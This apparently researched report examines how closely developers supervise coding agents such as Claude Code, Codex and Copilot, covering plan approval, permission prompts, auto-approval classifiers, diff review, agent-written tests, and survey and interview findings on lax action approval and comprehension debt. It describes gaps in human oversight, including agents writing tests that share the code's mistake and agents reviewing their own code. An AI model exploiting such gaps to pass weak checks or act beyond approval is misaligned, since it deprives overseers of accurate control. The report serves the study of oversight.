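# How much developers check the work of their coding agents

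## What there is to check when an agent writes the code

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines while a developer typed, and the developer accepted or rejected each suggestion. An agent takes a request in ordinary language, finds and edits the relevant files, runs commands and the program itself, and reports back, sometimes after hours of work. The developer supervises, deciding what the agent may do and whether to keep the result. Some developers still write much of the code themselves, while others practise vibe coding, in which the agent writes virtually all of it, though studies that count vibe coding each set their own threshold.

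Agents write far faster than people read, which raises the question of how much of the work developers check and how many mistakes they stop.

### From request to merged change

In a hypothetical example, a company charges its customers a monthly subscription, and a developer asks an agent to change the billing system so that customers who cancel partway through a month get a refund for the unused days. The developer can check the work at six points before the new code is added to the company's shared code.

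The first thing to check is the plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, in which the agent explores the code and writes out what it intends to do. Normally it cannot edit the source files until the developer approves the plan. The developer can also rewrite the plan or send it back. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this stage. If the plan treats every month as 30 days long, for example, the developer can correct it in one sentence.

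Once the agent starts work, it may show permission prompts, which are requests for approval before it runs a command, edits a file or reaches an outside service. The developer's decision on a prompt is an action approval. In the billing task, the prompts might cover an edit to the file that computes invoices, the installation of a date library and a script that queries the customer database. The number of prompts depends on a setting. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most such actions, while under an auto-approve setting it acts without asking each time. In Anthropic's version, auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, makes most of the decisions. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow from hostile text the agent has read.

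Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on three subscription plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, so Claude Code users who keep the default settings see few permission prompts. OpenAI's Codex sends prompts to the user by default, but the user can have a reviewer agent handle eligible ones. The automated reviewers in both products screen for dangerous actions but don't check whether the refund arithmetic is right.

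The developer can also watch the agent's progress. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a repeating loop in which the agent gathers context, acts and verifies the result. The developer can stop it with a key press or type a correction while it runs. According to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*, GitHub's agent works in its own temporary environment, so the developer follows a session log of its reasoning and tool use. Long tasks are especially worth watching, because when a conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can hold, Claude Code compresses it into a summary, and an early instruction such as "leave past invoices alone" can be lost.

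When the agent finishes, it leaves a diff, a line-by-line record of what it added to and removed from the code. Some developers approve each edit as the agent proposes it, while others let the agent finish and then read the whole diff.

Besides the diff, a developer can look at the results of the automated tests, style checks and builds that run on a change. These results deserve some suspicion when the agent also wrote the tests. Suppose a customer pays $62 a month and cancels after 15 days of March. Sixteen of the month's 31 days remain, so the customer should get $32 back. An agent that assumes 30-day months refunds $31, and if it writes a test on the same assumption, the test passes. This is a silent defect, a mistake in code that passes the automated checks the developer sees. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that when AI produces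 both the code and the tests, the tests no longer count as independent evidence, and the developer has to check whether they capture the intent as well.

The last checkpoint is the pull request, a proposed change that the developer or the agent submits for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when a repository requires approvals, approval from the developer who gave the agent the task doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else must also approve. But many repositories require no approvals, and a developer working alone can merge straight away. By default, GitHub doesn't run automated workflows on the agent's pull request until a person clicks to start them, because workflows can have access to secrets.

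### Code review before agents

Code review means reading and judging a change before it is merged. The author, a colleague or an AI reviewer can do it. In the 1970s, groups held formal meetings to go through the code line by line. Most companies now use a lighter process, in which the author posts a diff in a review tool and one or two colleagues comment when they have time.

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied that lighter form at Microsoft in 2012. They watched developers review, sorted 570 of their comments and surveyed managers and programmers. Two purposes stand out in their account. One is to find faults, which 44% of the programmers ranked as their first reason for reviewing. The other is to spread knowledge of the code. A reviewer learns how a part of the system works without having written it, the team hears what is changing,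 and more than one person can repair the billing code when its author is on holiday. (For a developer working alone, this purpose disappears.)

Code review caught fewer defects than its practitioners supposed. Only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to the difficulty of understanding a change. Reviewers found it hardest to work out why a change was made and what it affected, and those who already knew the files worked faster and noticed subtler problems. So code review, the standard people now use to judge how well agents' work is checked, was itself fairly shallow.

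Code review used to keep up with the code being written. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes this to luck, because experienced engineers happened to read code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it. Changes were also small. *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 case study of Google, found that the median change was 24 lines and the median developer reviewed four changes a week. A developer could read all of that and still have most of the week left.

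### What agents change

The person supervising an agent did not write the code. If a colleague had written it, the reviewer could ask what the change is for and which alternatives failed. Agents reason about such things as they work, but Osmani points out that the reasoning is usually lost once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose. Tools can recover some of the reasoning. GitHub, for example, puts a link to the session log in each of its agent's commit messages. But somebody has to find the time to read the log, and it shows how the agent carried out the task without providing a human judgment that it was the right task.

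Agents' changes are also larger. Wang and colleagues compared agents' solutions with reference solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. The agents' solutions were consistently longer, even for agents with high success rates. Extra lines take time to review whether or not they contain a mistake. Teams that adopt agents also tend to merge more changes.

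A developer can run several agents at once. Claude Code supports this through separate working directories, so one agent can build the refund feature while a second fixes the login page and a third updates the documentation. The developer then has three plans to approve and three diffs to read, and has to remember each task when coming back to it.

Finally, some of what an agent does doesn't appear in the diff. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) separates code review from action approval because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, even when the resulting code looks sound. In the billing task, the agent might try its refund formula on the live customer database instead of a test copy, and the sixty-line diff would not show it.

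The developer cannot always undo such an action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore the file later, but it cannot reverse an action on a remote database, an outside service or a deployment. For those actions, the main protection is the decision a person or a classifier makes beforehand, because even a careful reading of the diff afterwards comes too late.

### Why people watch reliable automation less closely

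Other industries had to supervise automated systems long before software development did. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and similar processes where automatic control had taken over the routine work, and human operators monitored it and stepped in when something went wrong. People are poorly suited to this job. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, and operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has run acceptably for a long time. They also lose the skills they would need to take over, because those skills depend on practice.

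Bainbridge also considered the remedy of making operators write readings into a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A permission prompt has the same weakness, since a developer can click "approve" without reading the command.

Later researchers called the decline in monitoring automation complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group detected far fewer of the routine's failures than the other group. When monitoring was their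 only task, participants detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later studies, also links complacency to other tasks competing for the operator's attention.

That condition fits a developer who is writing something else while three agents run, but much less a developer who is reviewing a single diff with nothing else to do. Reading code also differs from waiting for a gauge to move, because the reader actively looks for problems. The older work gives good reason to suspect that developers will check a reliable agent less closely, but it doesn't show how much less.

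### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

When someone claims that human checking keeps pace with agents, the claim can mean any of three things.

Coverage is the share of an agent's changes or actions that a person looks at. If an agent opens ten pull requests and people look at eight, coverage is 80%. Changes and actions need separate figures, since a developer may read every diff but none of the commands the agent runs.

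Depth is the time and attention a person gives to what they look at. Seconds per line or per prompt are a rough measure, since a person may have a diff open without reading it.

Catch rate is the share of real mistakes or dangerous actions that the person's check stops. It matters most and is the hardest to measure. Telemetry, the usage records that a tool or platform collects automatically, can show that someone approved a pull request and how long it stayed open, but nobody knows how many mistakes the approved code still contains. Researchers generally have to plant mistakes themselves to calculate a catch rate. Confidence is a poor substitute for that measurement, so *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates how vigilant people feel from what they do and whether it works.

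An invented example shows how the three can differ. A developer has two hours a day to read code. At first there are 400 new lines a day, with four mistakes. Then the developer starts using agents, and there are 2,000 new lines a day, with 20 mistakes.

| Invented figures, per day | Before agents | With agents, reads everything | With agents, reads the riskiest 400 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines | 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
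| Reading time | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Depth (seconds per line read) | 18 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Mistakes caught | 3 of 4 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 30% | 45% |
| Mistakes missed | 1 | 14 | 11 |

Depth falls because 7,200 seconds spread over 2,000 lines leaves 3.6 seconds per line. The fall in catch rate rests on the assumption that a hurried reader misses more mistakes. If that holds, the number of mistakes that slip through rises from one a day to 14. A manager who tracks only coverage would miss this rise because coverage stays at 100%. A manager who counts the mistakes found in review would think checking had improved, because that number rises from three a day to six.

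The last column assumes that 12 of the 20 mistakes are in the 400 lines that compute what customers pay, and that a developer who reads those lines at the old speed catches three in four of the mistakes in them. Coverage drops to 20%, yet this developer catches more mistakes than the one who skims everything. The advantage depends on knowing where the mistakes are. If they were spread evenly, the same 400 lines would contain only four, and the developer would catch three of the 20, or 15%.

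A low catch rate also does less harm when the agent makes fewer mistakes. If the 2,000 lines held one mistake instead of 20, a developer who caught 30% would let through 0.7 mistakes a day on average, fewer than before developers used agents. Whether checking has kept pace therefore depends on how many mistakes the agent makes as well as on the share the developer catches.

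## What developers report in surveys

Several organisations asked developers in 2025 and 2026 how much checking they do, and most of these organisations have a commercial interest in the answers. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) comes from a company whose main product, SonarQube, scans code for faults. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran a survey sponsored by the AI code review vendor CodeRabbit, and Kerner (2026) reported the results in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year and licenses its archive as data for improving AI. DORA is a research programme at Google, which sells AI coding tools, and its latest survey figures are in DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development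 Report*. Wu and colleagues, at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma, ran the only survey of the five restricted to people who currently use coding agents.

| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Interest of the organiser or sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBellis and colleagues (DORA) | June and July 2025 | Nearly 5,000 technology professionals | Google sells AI coding tools |
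| Sonar | October 2025 | 1,149 developers and managers who had used AI at work in the past year | Sells automated code checking |
| Stack Overflow | 2026, over seven weeks | 30,903 people, of whom 14,304 answered the question on trust | Licenses data to improve AI |
| Wu and colleagues | August and September 2026 | 203 current users of coding agents | University research |
| Kerner, on LeadDev | Published November 2026 | 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished | Sponsor sells AI code review |

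The two oldest surveys cover any code that AI helped write, including single lines accepted while typing. In October 2025, 25% of Sonar's respondents used agents regularly, and another 39% had experimented with them. The answers are therefore weaker evidence of how developers supervise an agent that changes twenty files at once.

### How far developers trust the code

Sonar asked developers how far they agreed with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct", and only 4% completely agreed. The company accurately describes the other 96% as not fully trusting AI code, but that group includes people who somewhat agreed and people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

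Trends in trust are hard to establish, but Stack Overflow's surveys found that developers' trust in the accuracy of AI tools fell between 2024 and 2025. The share who trusted it fell from 43% to 33% (Rowe, *Survey*, 2025), and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025).

By contrast, distrust fell among DORA's respondents over the same period. TechTarget reports that 39.2% of them trusted AI "a little" or "not at all" in 2024, and 30% in 2025. The two surveys reach different people and offer different answer options, so neither refutes the other, but citing only one can give a misleading impression of how developers' trust is changing.

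In 2026 Stack Overflow changed its question. Respondents now choose the circumstances in which they trust the output of AI tools or agents:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
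| Not sure, or I don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four trusting answers to get 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. That comparison isn't valid because the wording changed. Someone who trusts AI code only after checking it could have answered "distrust" in 2025 but would count as trusting in 2026. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 87% said they were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents. Many of them could also be among the 87% counted as trusting in 2026.

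In the most popular answer in 2026, almost half the respondents tie their trust to easy verification. The way they use the tools fits this, since a developer who knows the code can judge a change to it fairly quickly. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) lists generating code in familiar areas (67%) and debugging (61%) as the main uses in development, while only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The answer doesn't show what people do when verification is hard, as with a long diff in unfamiliar files.

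### How many check before they commit

The best-known figure on checking also comes from Sonar. Its respondents rated the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", where committing means recording a change in the project's history. The answers were:

| Response to "I always check…" | Share of 1,149 |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
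| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

Sonar's headline is that 48% of developers always check AI-generated code. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* misreported this as "Nearly half of software developers don't check AI-generated code". A developer who checks nine changes out of ten should not completely agree that they "always" check. Those who somewhat agreed probably check most of the time, and the 14% who disagreed were denying only that they always check, so the question doesn't measure how many developers never check.

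It also covers only checks made before a commit. Many developers commit work in progress several times a day and read the whole diff later, before they open a pull request or merge. They could truthfully say they don't always check before committing, even if they read every line before it reaches the shared code.

Much of the gap between 96% and 48% comes from the cutoffs Sonar chose. The 96% includes everyone who did not completely agree that the code is correct, while the 48% includes only those who completely agreed that they check it. If "somewhat agree" counted as checking, the 48% would rise to 75%. In *The AI trust gap*, Okuneva, a product marketing manager at Sonar, presents the two original figures together as a sign that companies need automated verification tools.

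Some inconsistency remains after this correction. In the sample, 14% disagreed that they always check AI code and at most 4% fully trusted it, so at least 10% had some doubt about the code and still admitted to letting some of it through unchecked. The true share is probably higher, because some of those who only somewhat agreed that they always check must skip checks too.

Surveys that ask about later checkpoints report higher figures. A 2025 survey by the software company Cloudsmith, also cited by ITPro, found that 67% actively review code before deployment. In LeadDev's survey, according to Kerner, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Because the samples differ, the difference between 48% and 82% doesn't measure how much checking happens between the commit and the merge. LeadDev's respondents also included managers, and they were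 describing developers in general rather than only their own habits.

The 82% figure reflects how much respondents say they review, and the same respondents' answers about how thoroughly they review were less reassuring. When asked about their understanding of AI-generated changes, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Both groups could miss a detail like the assumption of 30-day months in the refund example.

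### Careful with code, less careful with commands

None of those questions covers what the agent does while it works. Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about both reviewing the code and approving the agent's actions.

They recruited through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6. This brought in 583 submissions, 492 of them through the social media channel, and the researchers ended up keeping about a third:

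| Stage of screening | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | | 583 |
| Incomplete, duplicate, failed attention check, declared itself a bot, or other fault | 122 | 461 |
| Finished too quickly | 251 | 210 |
| Suspicious on manual review | 7 | 203 |

The speed test accounted for most of the exclusions. The questionnaire should have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but completion times from the social media channel fell into two clusters, one much faster than the other. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the clusters and dropped everyone from that channel who finished in under 13 minutes. One of the seven answers they removed by hand began "A strong survey response would be:", a sign that someone had pasted in a chatbot's reply.

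This screening probably excluded some honest respondents who answered quickly. Other online surveys may also contain unreliable responses, since paid respondents and AI agents can both fill in a form without reading it. Wu and colleagues checked their main results separately for each of the two recruitment channels and found the same direction in both.

Of the 202 people who answered the question on code review, 105 (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents generate. The researchers also asked how often people approve seven types of action without close review, including reading secrets such as passwords and access keys, running destructive commands, and changing the configuration of live systems. Across the whole sample, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The most common was access to the internet and other outside services, which 36% often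 approved without close review, compared with 21% for secrets and other sensitive files.

Of the 105 careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly less than the 67% of other developers who did.

The sample is too small to show that the two groups behave identically. The odds of loose approval among careful reviewers were 0.77 times the odds among the rest (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), so careful reviewers could be a good deal stricter about actions or somewhat looser. The 61% figure is a firmer finding, and it shows that developers who review code carefully do not always scrutinise actions.

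Developers who said they inspect diffs, however, were less likely to readily approve four of the seven types of action: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing production configuration, and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The wording may also matter, because "I inspect diffs" describes a definite activity, whereas "I review carefully" is partly a self-assessment.

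Approving a request without close review is sometimes reasonable, since a developer who has watched an agent run the same test command forty times has little reason to study it again. The survey didn't cover allowlists, with which developers approve chosen commands in advance, so its results don't show how many dangerous requests reached a prompt at all. Low stakes don't obviously explain the lack of close review, though. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported approving without close review more often than other respondents for six of the seven types of request.

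### Who gives agents more freedom

Wu and colleagues tested whether developers supervise agents more closely where mistakes are more serious. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how independently they let agents work on each of 11 activities. The ratings partly fit that pattern. About half of respondents gave agents high autonomy, a 4 or a 5, for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning.

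But the ratings varied far more between developers than between activities such as documentation and security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance, and average differences between activities accounted for 2.1%.

The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular activities. One developer might trust an agent with tests and watch it closely on design, while another does the reverse. These preferences would cancel out in the averages and make the activity look unimportant, so the result doesn't show that developers ignore what the agent is working on. Part of the 27.6% could also reflect how people use rating scales, because some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. Still, the result suggests that two colleagues on the same code may supervise their agents very differently unless the team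 agrees on rules.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with closer review or more safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in the 11 activities with approval of the seven action types. In 48 of the 77 pairs, higher autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review. They found no link between autonomy and safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access, in any of the 110 pairs they tested.

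Respondents who knew about the dangers were more likely to skip close review. About three quarters (147 people) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with passwords written into it. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such incident or concern.

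After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited, the odds of loose approval were 2.76 times as high among those aware of incidents as among those unaware. The adjustment hardly narrowed the gap, which suggests that it doesn't arise mainly because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The confidence interval runs from 1.32 to 5.78, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

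Developers who know the risks may be more lax about approvals because they rely more on watching the agent and interrupting it, which 57% of the whole sample said they do. Some people also tick more boxes than others on any questionnaire, which would make them appear both better informed and more lax. Warnings alone probably won't produce careful approvals, but the survey doesn't establish that hearing about an incident makes a developer careless.

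### Whether reviewers say they can keep up

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. More than half found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and about half had trouble spotting problems in code that looks plausible.

LeadDev's survey results are similar, although the survey's sponsor sells a remedy. Kerner reports that 45% of respondents named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before the team adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Thirty-eight percent said review cycles had slowed, while 25% said they had sped up. The figures on review speed are the most persuasive because respondents could report a change in either direction, and a quarter reported an improvement.

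Developers disagree about whether AI code is harder to review. Sonar found that 38% think it takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, while 27% think it takes less. The company's publicity tends to leave out the second figure. Among developers with up to ten years' experience, 40% found AI code more demanding to review, compared with 29% of those with at least twenty. The more experienced group was also less likely to agree that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable (48% against 66%). They may choose more suitable tasks for AI, spot its errors faster, or be overconfident, but a survey can't establish which of these explains the difference.

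Developers' understanding suffers as well as their speed. Only 26% of LeadDev's respondents were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The other 74% may include people who are fairly confident, so this figure calls for the same caution as Sonar's 96%. Human-written changes are also a modest standard for comparison, since Microsoft's reviewers were already struggling to understand their colleagues' changes in 2012. It is more telling that half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent-generated code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

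Organisations have responded partly by using AI for review too. In LeadDev's survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. This is compatible with the 82% who report manually reviewing most or all AI code, since an agent can review a change before a person does. But an agent that assumed 30-day months when writing the refund code may make the same assumption when reviewing it.

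Kerner reports that 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags, but this offers only partial protection. That person can dismiss false alarms but won't learn of a mistake the tool missed without reading the rest of the change. Reviewers also can't easily focus on the riskiest changes, since 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which ones need deeper scrutiny.

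Developers can do more reviewing and still have less work overall. In the North Carolina State sample, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. The activity most often rated that demanding was understanding code they had not written. For the half who reported both, agents seem to have removed much of the routine work and left a smaller amount of tiring work, much as Bainbridge described in process plants.

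### What self-reports can support

The people who answer these surveys chose to do so. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. A sample of 30,903 doesn't correct this bias. The bias may even be growing, because many developers now take simple questions to an AI tool instead of the site, and those who use agents most may never see the invitation. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* thanks members of the company's user forum on code checking for answering, and they probably care more about checking code than most developers do. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current agent users, which leaves out anyone who gave up on agents because supervising them was too much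 trouble.

The survey questions are also loosely worded. Wu and colleagues let respondents decide what "carefully" means, and the answers suggest that they interpreted it differently. Since 52% said they carefully review most or all generated code and 69% said line-by-line review cannot keep up, at least a fifth of the sample must have said both. Some of them may limit how much code their agents produce, while others presumably count something less than reading every line as careful review. Only 56% of respondents listed inspecting diffs among the ways they review agents' code.

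Developers also have a reason to overstate how much they check, since checking code is part of the job and skipping it looks unprofessional. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. So the 50% who said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand probably deserve more weight than the 52% who said they review carefully. Honest respondents can also be wrong. In a timed trial by the AI evaluation group METR, developers misjudged whether AI had made them faster. Approvals are similarly easy to misremember, and usage logs are a better record of them.

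How much developers say they distrust AI is a particularly poor measure of how much they check its work. Harvey writes in *DORA 2025* that the barriers to trust include losing skills, losing jobs and malicious use, as well as wrong code. A developer who distrusts AI because it threatens their career has no special reason to read its diffs more closely. Another may trust an agent because they have checked its work for months and found few mistakes.

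The surveys show that many developers doubt what agents produce, that most report looking at the code, and that a substantial share admit to approving things they haven't fully examined or understood. They give a rough idea of how much code developers check, but only hints of how closely they check it. None of the surveys can show what share of defects developers catch, and few employers could supply that figure, since only 22% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organisation tracks the defects that escape review and reach production.

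## What interviews and observation show about how developers supervise agents

Surveys reveal little about why developers approve agents' code despite doubting it. Researchers have looked for the reasons by interviewing developers at length and watching them work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) give the most detailed account of the checking itself in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. In July and August 2025 they held hour-long interviews with 17 people who used agents in their jobs, 12 of them daily. They asked participants what they did before, during and after an agent's run, how they spotted mistakes and where they got stuck.

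The three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells GitHub Copilot. Twelve of the participants worked there too, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. A small sample recruited through contacts can show why someone skips a check and what they look at instead, but not how common the habit is. For example, several participants relied heavily on passing tests, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues only 38% said they rely on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing agents' code.

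### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four kinds of oversight. Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits on what it may do and write standing instructions about the project. Then they plan the task with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces. They can watch the agent while it runs, and they review the result afterwards. This division partly reflects the order of the interview questions.

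Participants put very different amounts of effort into setting limits on their agents. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, however they configured it.

Participants rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did only glanced at it. The researchers suggest that the tasks were too short to need watching. On production software, participants usually delegated jobs that took the agent a minute or less. When they suspected trouble, it was often because a run was taking unusually long.

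Developers don't necessarily pay more attention to longer runs. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, one planned the next task and another sometimes watched YouTube. A third checked the agent's progress now and then and stopped it if something seemed badly wrong.

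Developers therefore do most of their checking after the run, and how strictly they check depends on what the code is for. One participant in the Microsoft study read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) also reviewed production code more rigorously than internal or experimental work.

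### Why review after the run is hard

Developers find it harder to review code they didn't write. One participant spent quite a while working out where to make a change as small as adjusting a font size. Another compared agents' code to someone else's handwriting, which takes longer to read than your own.

When participants asked the agent to correct a mistake, they felt they had to review the whole change again, since the agent might have altered other parts unnecessarily.

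Suppose the agent's first version of the refund feature from the earlier example is 300 lines long, and the developer sends it back four times. Each fix replaces existing lines, so the length stays the same.

| Version (invented figures) | What the developer asked for | Lines read if rereading everything | Lines read if reading only the latest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund unused days as credit on the next invoice | 300 | 300 |
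| 2 | Use the real length of the month | 300 | 20 |
| 3 | Leave past invoices alone | 300 | 40 |
| 4 | Round to the nearest cent | 300 | 10 |
| 5 | Pay the refund to the customer's card instead | 300 | 30 |
| Total | | 1,500 | 400 |

At 18 seconds a line, reading everything each time takes seven and a half hours, while reading only the latest changes takes two hours. A developer who rereads everything but has only two hours can spend 4.8 seconds on each line. People read familiar code faster, but they are also more likely to skim it.

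Review tools can show what changed between two versions, so the developer doesn't have to reread everything to find the agent's edits. But the developer can then miss lines the agent should have changed and didn't. In version 5, the agent might add the card refund but leave in place the line that takes $32 off the next invoice, so the customer would get the refund twice. The invoice line was correct when the developer read it in version 1, and it doesn't appear among the latest changes.

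Agents may also need more rounds of correction than people do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Developers can avoid another round by making the correction themselves, which also means they know exactly what changed. Those in Park and colleagues' study did this when the fix was simple or quicker to make than to explain.

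### The shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts developers use to review an agent's work faster. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it did, take passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skim for anything odd, and trust the agent on subjects they don't know. Each shortcut misses different mistakes, but the researchers see them as necessary adaptations because nobody can take in everything an agent produces.

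Relying on tests works only if the tests are good. One participant argued that developers could ignore the source code entirely if the tests fully captured what the designer wanted and a human took full responsibility for them. Few projects meet that condition. Wang and colleagues note that developers rarely write a set of tests before prompting an AI tool, so they usually get the tests along with the code.

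Skimming can catch a missing file or a function nobody needs. One participant looked at the name, inputs and output of every function before sharing the code, and compared the agent's work with the agent's summary of it. Neither check would expose the refund function's assumption that every month has 30 days, because the function takes the same inputs and returns an amount with or without that assumption. The agent's explanations are also unreliable. Another participant estimated that about 10% of them were wrong, and that the agent stated those just as confidently as the rest.

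The most worrying shortcut is trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects, because checking then weakens where the developer is least able to spot a mistake. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but a full review is little evidence of how many mistakes someone so new to Go would catch. Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

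Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, saw a similar pattern when they watched 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each. The nine working in their own field carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, but they still kept track of the agent's decisions and tried out the program, and two refused to let it install certain software packages. (The remaining developer wrote the code himself.) Three people are too few to establish a rule, but the interviews suggest a plausible reason for the difference.

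### When there is too much to read

Developers find it harder to avoid shortcuts when there is more code to check. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* All of them build coding agents or related tools, and 18 also use agents in their daily work. One said that people "have started to give up" on reading a week's commits, which used to contain a few hundred lines and now contain 10,000 or 20,000.

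At 18 seconds a line, 10,000 lines would take 50 hours to read, more than a normal working week. The figure is one person's rough estimate, and it isn't clear whether the commits came from one developer or a team. Most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, so their experience may not be typical. But the complaint is more credible because people who build agents have little reason to exaggerate the trouble agents cause.

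Another interviewee said pull requests were piling up because colleagues were producing work quickly without reviewing all of it. Others merged code they didn't understand so they wouldn't slow down. One compared a known problem in AI-generated code to a landmine that might eventually explode. Lyu and colleagues call it comprehension debt when developers knowingly accept code before they can explain it or change it safely.

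Some teams respond by handing later bugs back to an agent and relying on tests to check the repair. This keeps the software running but doesn't help anyone understand it better. In a survey after the interviews, 53.9% of respondents rated this approach effective, compared with 83.8% for writing recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reports that developers can also lose understanding of the code without noticing, as long as it works and passes its tests. Code review reveals this loss only if reviewers ask about the reasoning and assumptions behind a change, and reviewers who look only at test results would have no reason to ask.

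### Whether a plan can replace reading

If developers can't read code as fast as an agent writes it, they might do more checking before it starts. Huang and colleagues concluded that experienced developers control agents by planning the work and validating the results. They based this on the 13 observed sessions and a survey of 99 developers, most of them active in AI-related projects on GitHub.

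Their participants planned, but they also checked the agent's work. Two had plans of 70 or more steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all 13 developers was 1.8 steps per prompt. They could look at the result of each small batch before the next one built on it. They knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

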